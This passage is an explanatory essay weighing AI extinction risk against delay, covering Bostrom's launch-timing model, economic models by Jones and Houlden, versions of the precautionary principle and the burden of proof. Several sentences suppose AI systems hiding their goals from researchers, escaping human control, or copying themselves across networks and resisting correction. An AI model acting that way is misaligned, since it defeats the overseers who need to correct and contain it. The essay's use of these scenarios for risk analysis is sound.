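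In the model, the longest waits come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting achieves so little. A 50% risk that fell by 1% a year would still be 45% after a decade, and 22% of people in the model would have died by then. If progress is very fast, an early launch is also better, because research soon removes most of the danger.

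In the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is very large. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should wait nine years and then launch at a risk of 32%, which would give them a life expectancy of about 774 years. Launching immediately would give them 700 years. Waiting 45 years for the risk to fall to 5% would give them about 460, because two-thirds of them would have died in the meantime.

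Discounting future years strengthens the model's case for caution. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of a life instead of multiplying it by 35. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. In the example above, the best wait rises from nine years to 15. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait falls to about six years. If life would be much better still, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want those benefits sooner.

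People may also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the waits, but most remain short.

His more elaborate models separate the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system, and to stay fast for about a year. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system is built, and sometimes to hurry beforehand to get there sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, which might not come if the system could hide its goals from researchers.

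Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself, since nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might also push development into military programmes or less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. He worries less about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

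### Consent and unequal shares

Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, though he doesn't insist that everyone agree.

He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects they would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but it fits Noetel's survey, in which half of Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for large benefits.

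Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out. Readers may take the paper as a case for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The title restricts the paper to "existing people", and Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work. But he makes the surgery comparison without that restriction in the first line of his abstract, the part most likely to reach policymakers.

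The model also uses average life expectancy, which doesn't show who gains. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off would favour launching sooner. This assumes that they would receive the treatments. If only a tenth of humanity did, and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would be justified under the model at a risk of up to 77%. Yet any risk would shorten the expected lives of the other nine-tenths.

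In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the model, a launch that is certain to kill half of humanity is therefore equivalent to a 50% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 4 billion people for certain. Yet the survivors could rebuild, so anyone who cares about later generations should think the gamble is worse.

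### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted future people and reached a very different conclusion, that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. He estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose only a small fraction of the total.

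The 2026 paper doesn't contradict this, because Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to give more weight to speed, as those people must live long enough to enjoy the benefits.

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this danger against progress in safety. Suppose the danger is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is then in about 64 years, when the AI risk is about 2%. People who cared enough about their descendants to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy could wait 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

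Concern for the future can also be a reason to move faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 paper that he later developed with Philip Trammell, suggested that humanity is in a time of perils for an economic reason, because it can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. For example, if the danger is 0.2% a year, the risk of catastrophe is 18% over a century but under 10% over 50 years.

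But if faster growth also doubled the annual danger, the total would be 18% again. The argument works best for dangers that continue until people have protection, such as nuclear war. If the main danger is a single launch of a badly designed superintelligence, faster growth leaves less time to make it safe.

### Riches and longer lives

If AI mainly made people richer, the risk worth taking would depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop using AI when a year of life becomes worth more than 10 times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that life then outweighs the 10% gain. A year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. This multiple rises as people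 grow richer, since they benefit less from further purchases and have more to lose by dying.

The multiple rises faster when h, the measure of risk aversion in the discussion of fat tails, is higher, because extra consumption then loses its value faster. If h is 1, the multiple reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If h is 2, it reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so people should use AI for four and a half years and accept a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at all, whether h is 1 or 2.

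Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| What AI brings | h = 1.01 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

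Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when h is 2 or more, because utility then has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify much more risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk. He assumes a death rate of 1% a year and an effective discount rate of 1%, so a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing everything brings the expected value back to 50 years. So the case for accepting a large risk relies mostly on AI extending lives, as it does in Bostrom's model.

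Jones finds that giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and h = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate alone, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The increase is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the population levels off, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

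Jones's models imply that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and would tolerate less risk than his tables suggest.

In Jones's simplest model, the economy grows only while people use AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, instead assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, which makes using AI less attractive. In one case, the optimal length of time to use it falls from 37 years to 15.

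Houlden also considers a six-month pause before AI-driven growth begins. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, and the pause would lower that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and if either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The gain can be as much as 3.3% of the value of the future, while typical losses are around 0.4%.

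When Houlden allowed pauses of any length, the best pause in some cases was five years or even 13, enough to cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had caused it to miss some of the best solutions, and that the corrected code finds more cases in which a pause is worthwhile. He also warns that pausing makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research.

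### Waiting to learn

Waiting has another benefit if people learn whether a technology is dangerous before they commit to it. Suppose adopting a new technology is worth 100 if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it will cause permanent damage worth 1,000. Adopting it now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Suppose a year's wait would reduce the benefit to 90 but show for certain whether the technology was dangerous. People would then adopt it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it had only a one-in-five chance of exposing a dangerous technology. If people learned nothing by waiting, they would just lose part of the benefit.

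If people could undo the damage from a technology, they would gain little by waiting, since they could adopt it now and abandon it at the first sign of trouble. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) analyse a more realistic case in which society learns about the risks over time and some of the harm is hard to reverse. They find that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. They also find that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology can do more harm. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

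People may learn more by using a technology than by waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them. This approach works for dangers that show up on a small scale, such as faulty medical advice. An experiment with a system that might escape human control is safe only if the researchers can contain the system, and whether they can is part of what the experiment would test.

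### Does delay cost lives?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of the world's population. If a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths. The expected number of lives saved by the delay would be higher than that if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 10% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the delay saves an expected 80 million lives. If the research removes only a twentieth, the delay saves 40 million and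 probably isn't worth it. So Andreessen is right that delay could lead to deaths, but whether more lives would be lost than saved depends on how much safer the extra time makes AI.

A year's delay would probably cause fewer than 62 million deaths. Even a superintelligence might not prevent every death, and Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and take years to reach most of the world. A pause on the most capable general systems also wouldn't have to stop researchers from using specialized AI to find drugs. If such work made people confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom calculates that they would lose less by waiting 50 years than by waiting ten at present death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the choice between launching soon and waiting depends heavily on it. But a delay would also leave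 people exposed for longer to wars and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent.

Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the actual number. He chose that rate to give a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula gives a best wait of nine years, when the risk is 32%. With the actual death rate of 0.78%, it gives 28 years, when the risk is 12%. The best wait is between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

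## What does the precautionary principle require?

Nobody knows the numbers that Bostrom's model requires for deciding when to launch a superintelligence. Some people approach such decisions with the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The mildest rules only stop people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while the strictest would end the development of advanced AI.

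### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a similar rule for AI, a government couldn't refuse to act merely because nobody had proved that an AI system could escape human control. But the rule doesn't identify the right measures, and the government would still need something like the break-even calculation to find out whether a measure is cost-effective.

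Other versions are much stricter. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) contrasts the Rio wording with a statement that scientists, officials and activists issued after a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement covers any threat to health or the environment, even one that is neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Some environmental groups would forbid an activity until scientific evidence shows that it will do no damage.

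Sunstein also reports a classification by Richard Stewart, another legal scholar. The table adds an example of what each version might mean for AI.

| Version | Rule | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may require safety tests before anyone has shown that AI can escape control |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which people have found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of abilities that tests associate with danger |
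| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Developers adopt the strongest known security and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless it poses no appreciable risk | Nobody builds a more capable system until its developer has shown that it is safe |

Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions. He still finds them useful, because some people demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

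### Risks on every side

Sunstein rejects the strong versions because he thinks they forbid every option. Suppose a rule requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health or safety, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. The rule forbids building advanced AI, since AI might kill people. But it also forbids a halt, which might kill people by delaying medical treatments or by leaving development to less careful groups.

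Sunstein argues that people often overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign. A death caused by AI would be a change for the worse from the way things are now, while a cancer death that AI might have prevented looks like part of the ordinary course of life. Countries are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and less cautious about mad cow disease.

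Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version doesn't require people to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. He says it mainly makes companies research their products' dangers before anyone is harmed. This is a good answer if regulators may approve a product despite some remaining risk. It doesn't help a defender of the prohibitory version, who would have to find an option with no appreciable risk.

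Another answer is to apply the principle only to the worst harms. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein himself defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future, and regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities. The first reason corrects a mistake in how people calculate expected value, so it supports no more spending than a correct calculation would.

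In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes a separate rule for irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or how likely such a harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, a government might keep a register of large computing centres so that it could enforce a halt if one became necessary. The register would cost far less than a halt, and the government might never need to use it. But the option has value only if people would recognize the danger in time.

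Narrowing the principle to catastrophes removes many of the conflicts Sunstein complains about, since most of the harms from halting AI development are not catastrophic. It doesn't remove all of them, because humanity might fail to stop an engineered pandemic without advanced AI. If any imaginable route to catastrophe counts, the narrower principle still forbids both halting and continuing.

Defenders of precaution therefore require the threat to be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars on all sides of the debate agree about this. Defenders then have to decide what counts as realistic. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this difficulty in the debate about whether people should take precautions in case AI systems can suffer. Those precautions apply only above some probability of sentience, so someone who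 can't tell whether a system is above the threshold can't confidently apply the rule. The same difficulty arises for extinction, because a threshold of 1% by 2100 would fall between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to specify when extreme caution makes sense. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot. If the chance of the bullet were known to be one in 10 million, A might be the better choice, but in the example nobody knows the chances.

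Following maximin can lead to absurd choices when the worst outcomes are mild. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. The worst outcome of a ban is that nothing changes, so the ban is the better choice under maximin.

Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care very little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risky option could have an outcome they can hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be credible. A halt to developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) meets some of these conditions better than others.

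Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Many economists would answer that people's decisions reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make decisions about risks, such as cars and strangers, but that those decisions don't tell us the true odds.

He concedes that regulators can usually give at least a range for the risk, and a range is sometimes enough. The ten-year moratorium described earlier broke even at a 0.9% risk if it removed half the danger, so someone sure that the risk was between 1% and 5% could support it without knowing anything more. A range from 0.1% to 25%, like the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups, wouldn't be enough to decide whether to support it, and maximin might have a role in such cases.

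People can have reason to focus on the worst case even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is a dislike of vague probabilities, which leads people to decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is giving bad outcomes extra weight, which people can do even with known odds. A person who trusts a 10% estimate could use the second reason, but she would still be weighing outcomes by their probabilities, though more cautiously, and could not use Gardiner's argument.

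The hardest condition for a halt to meet is that there be little to lose. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein finds that implausible even for climate change, and says that eliminating the worst case for AI would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. If AI could greatly extend people's lives, someone with a fatal illness would lose a great deal from a long halt.

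A pause that lasted only a year or two, or that exempted specialized AI for finding drugs, would come closer because it would put less at stake. Most people would still not regard the losses as trivial.

Sunstein calls the argument for maximin trivial when people would lose almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, since they obviously should avoid it. If the condition is relaxed to cover cases where they would lose a lot, the advice is no longer trivial, but Gardiner's reason for following it no longer applies. For these cases, Sunstein suggests that regulators make a rough comparison between how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones and how much they would lose by avoiding it. For AI, extinction is far worse than a lost decade of growth, so the comparison favours caution as long as a halt would really prevent extinction. The extent to which it would do so is r in the break-even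 formula, which regulators would still have to estimate even if p is unknown.

**Unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction is plainly an outcome people can hardly accept. But maximin compares the worst outcomes of each option, and halting AI development could also end in extinction, through a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI would have helped prevent. If both options have the same worst outcome, maximin doesn't favour either. A defender could say that extinction by AI is a realistic threat and extinction through a lack of AI is not. That may be right, but it is a judgement about probabilities, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

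Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were another good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster once made a similar argument against nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date", and takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single rule captures precaution. It draws on navigation, where people take care in several ways that can't be ranked as weaker or stronger.

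### Proportionate precautions

A threat can be realistic enough to justify some response without justifying a halt. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat, and he divides proportionality into two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that, among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly ones.

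The consistency test answers Sunstein's charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Suppose someone supports a worldwide halt to AI development because there is a credible account of how AI could cause extinction. If there is an equally credible account of how the halt could cause a catastrophe, for example by driving development into secret military programmes, she can't use that version of the principle to support the halt. She could look for a different precaution, or demand stronger evidence before a threat counts, as long as she applied the same standard to the risks of AI and the risks of the halt. A requirement to safety-test the most capable systems would pass the consistency test more easily, since it is harder to describe how it would lead to disaster.

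If testing and a halt would make people equally safe, testing is the more efficient choice. Efficiency is less of a guide if the halt would be safer, because someone must then decide whether the extra safety is worth the extra cost. In its 2000 guidelines, which Sunstein considers mostly sensible, the European Commission tells officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. It also tells them to treat similar risks similarly, and accepts that a risk can rarely be reduced to zero. Applied this way, the principle is close to cost-benefit analysis with a greater willingness to act on incomplete evidence.

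### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harm from *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses half her money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep betting. Taleb and his colleagues would apply the precautionary principle, instead of cost-benefit analysis, only to ruin that could spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. They would use ordinary risk management for everything else.

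If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a 1% risk of ruin is taken 100 times, the chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in 10,000 risk, which also leaves about a 37% chance of survival after 10,000 trials. As the number of trials grows, the chance of survival approaches zero.

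An average can hide this. Suppose each round of a game doubles a player's money with 99% probability and otherwise ruins her for good. Her expected wealth nearly doubles every round, so a person who maximized expected wealth would never stop. Yet her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only about 1 in 23,000. The average stays high because the tiny share of players who survive become unimaginably rich. Later good rounds can't make up for a bad one, as they could in a game without ruin, because the first bad round ends the game.

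Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That conclusion is too strong if people take the risk only a limited number of times, since a one-in-10,000 risk taken 100 times brings only a 1% chance of ruin. It is also too strong if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1% the first time and halves each time after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

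They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so counts as an infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. As with the infinite losses discussed earlier, this argument helps people choose only if some option carries no risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues think going without a new technology carries no such risk, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That record doesn't cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which would remain in a world without advanced AI.

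### One gamble or many?

The paper by Taleb and colleagues is about crops, but some AI disasters fit its description of systemic ruin. A system that copied itself across the world's networks and resisted correction would do harm that spread everywhere and couldn't be undone. Faulty medical advice from a chatbot would not cause harm of this kind. The chance of ruin accumulates over repeated gambles, so the case for caution is stronger the more separate gambles people take in building AI.

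If everything depends on a single launch of a superintelligence, as in Bostrom's timing model, a 1% risk is taken only once, so it doesn't accumulate. Someone might still refuse to take it.

Small risks add up if each major new AI system carries an independent risk of causing ruin. Suppose developers release 24 systems a year. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin, the risk over a decade is about 2.4%. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance, it is about 21%.

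The risks are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that current training methods fail in every system above a certain level of ability, and that otherwise they work in all of them. The chance that at least one of a hundred such systems is dangerous would then be 1%, whereas it would be about 63% if each system had an independent 1% risk. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, since developers share methods but also make their own mistakes.

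Taleb and colleagues have a broader reply to people who see AI as a single gamble. If taking a small risk of ruin is reasonable because it is a one-off, so is taking the next one. A society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction once a decade, each time for a different technology, would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. So even if advanced AI is launched only once, a policy of accepting such launches repeats the gamble. This is a good reason to set the limit for any one technology much lower than 1%. It doesn't show that the limit should be zero, because forgoing a technology that could reduce other risks of ruin is also a choice societies make repeatedly.

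### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the most direct application of the principle to extinction by AI. They divide technological risks into those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible but can't put a probability on, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the disputed group and argue that the principle can apply there too. They say waiting for proof could be fatal because, with a system beyond human control, people may have only one chance to get it right.

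They conclude that governments already have a legal duty to regulate. Their argument combines the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats. They cite as support treaties on climate change, the oceans and biodiversity, and the principle's spread from the environment to public health.

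The argument from those treaties to AI is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. They rely partly on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which an international tribunal referred only to a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. Even if governments have a duty to do something about the risk, a government could argue that it had met that duty by requiring safety tests.

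Sunstein's 2024 essay is more hesitant about AI. He thinks eliminating the worst case may be reasonable when people can't assign probabilities, but sees serious problems if doing so is very costly, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. Halting frontier AI might have all three problems. He ends the essay with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

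### Permissionless innovation and resilience

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends nearly the opposite rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would let people experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and he would deal with most problems as they arise. He argues that people learn to use a technology safely through trial and error, and that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes.

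This works well when people can recover from the errors. Taleb and colleagues would largely agree about such cases, since they favour small-scale tinkering whose failures stay local. The disagreement is over whether an error with advanced AI could be impossible to recover from. Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover that possibility, but only if people can make a compelling case before the harm occurs, using the kind of theoretical arguments that sceptics distrust.

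Narayanan and Kapoor propose a third approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave people time to adapt. Because experts disagree deeply about the risks, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that would help no matter which experts are right. They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. For example, governments could strengthen cyber defences, collect reports of AI incidents and protect whistleblowers.

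They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments. Such restrictions are hard to enforce, and they could leave society dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect everyone. If a dangerous model escaped the restrictions anyway, people would have little practice defending themselves. Supporters of a halt can accept this objection to concentrating AI, since a halt would also apply to the leading companies, but they would still have to explain how to enforce the halt.

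Resilience can reduce the damage from a disaster, which economists call self-insurance, and it can also prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor would place most defences against misuse outside the AI model. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to build a virus. These defences are useful against human attackers, who need other people's goods and services to do harm. They would be less reliable against an AI system that was better than its defenders at finding weaknesses, and resilience cannot help people recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of loss of control as speculative, but someone who thinks it likely has reason to want more than resilience.

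## Who has to prove their case?

Sceptics want proof that AI is dangerous before anyone restricts it, while their opponents want proof that it is safe before anyone builds more of it. Lawyers distinguish the *burden of proof*, which is the duty to make the case, from the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the case must be. Whoever has the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person suing has the burden, but only needs to show that her claim is more likely true than not.

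The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose everyone agrees that society should act if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, but the evidence is consistent with any figure from 0.01% to 10%. Neither side can then prove its case, so if supporters of action have to show that the probability is above 0.1%, society does not act, whereas if developers have to show that it is below 0.1%, they have to stop.

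### A standard based on the costs of error

The standard of proof can depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

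For AI, let N be the cost of acting needlessly and F the cost of failing to act when the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, and the action always works, acting is better when

p × F > (1 − p) × N,

which means when

p > N / (N + F).

If acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to act against a real danger does 999, action is justified when the probability of danger is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Someone could be 99.8% sure that there is no danger and still have good reason to act.

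The standard of proof is again the break-even probability. Suppose an action costs 1 whether or not the danger is real, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If the action is sure to work, failing to act against a real danger is worse by 999, and people should act when the probability of danger, p, is above 0.1%. The standard rises if the action may not work. If it prevents the catastrophe only with probability r, people should act when p is above 0.001/r, which is 1% for an action with a one-in-ten chance of working and 10% for one with a one-in-100 chance.

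The action might also cause a catastrophe, for example by driving development into secret military programmes. If it adds h to the probability of catastrophe, people should act only when

p > (0.001 + h) / r.

| Chance that the action works | Risk that the action adds | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.1% |
| 50% | None | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.4% |
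| 50% | 1 percentage point | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1 percentage point | 11% |

More restrictive measures need stronger evidence. American police can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to make an arrest, and a jury needs much stronger evidence to convict. Similarly, weak evidence of danger can justify making developers report accidents, but a worldwide moratorium needs stronger evidence, including evidence that it would work.

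Here p is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the proposed action. That is easy to define for asteroids, which nobody would otherwise deflect. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that it is much harder to define for AI, because there is no clear case of "doing nothing". Companies already try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. A government can still compare a particular rule with current practice, so the reader went too far in concluding that such probabilities are useless. But two people's estimates may differ only because they assume different amounts of ordinary safety work.

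### The sceptics' case

Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a good guide to what to believe, but the standard for acting can be much lower. Suppose someone starts by giving AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, then finds evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to about 0.1%. She still thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but the probability is now about high enough to justify spending $1 on a precaution that would reliably prevent a $1,000 loss.

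Which claims are extraordinary is also debatable. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio sees no scientific reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible, and notes that computers already surpass people at many specialized tasks. In a 2017 reply to the critic Maciej Cegłowski, MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, granted that it makes sense to be suspicious of people who look like cranks. But it argued that a listener who has heard their arguments should judge those, since one apparent crank may have no good argument that UFOs will land in Greenland while another has good arguments that human-level AI will arrive within a century.

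In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen objects that claims about AI's dangers are unscientific. He asks what hypothesis the people who fear AI are testing, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Researchers can answer part of this by testing whether AI systems hide what they have done, recognize tests, or break out of a closed environment. But nobody can safely test whether people would lose control of a system far more capable than themselves. The claim that such a system would be safe is just as hard to test, so his objection doesn't show who should have the burden of proof.

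Narayanan and Kapoor give the sceptics a political argument. They argue that a government owes people an explanation if it forces them to act on a forecast, unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, whom people can ignore. They think a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. They think an explanation matters even more when a policy imposes a heavy burden and some people bear much more of it than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from them.

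Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof is asymmetric. People who cite high estimates to justify restrictions must defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that they are inflated. Critics don't have an equal duty to investigate whether the estimates are too low, though they would if somebody used low estimates to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need not justify cheaper policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, to every reasonable person.

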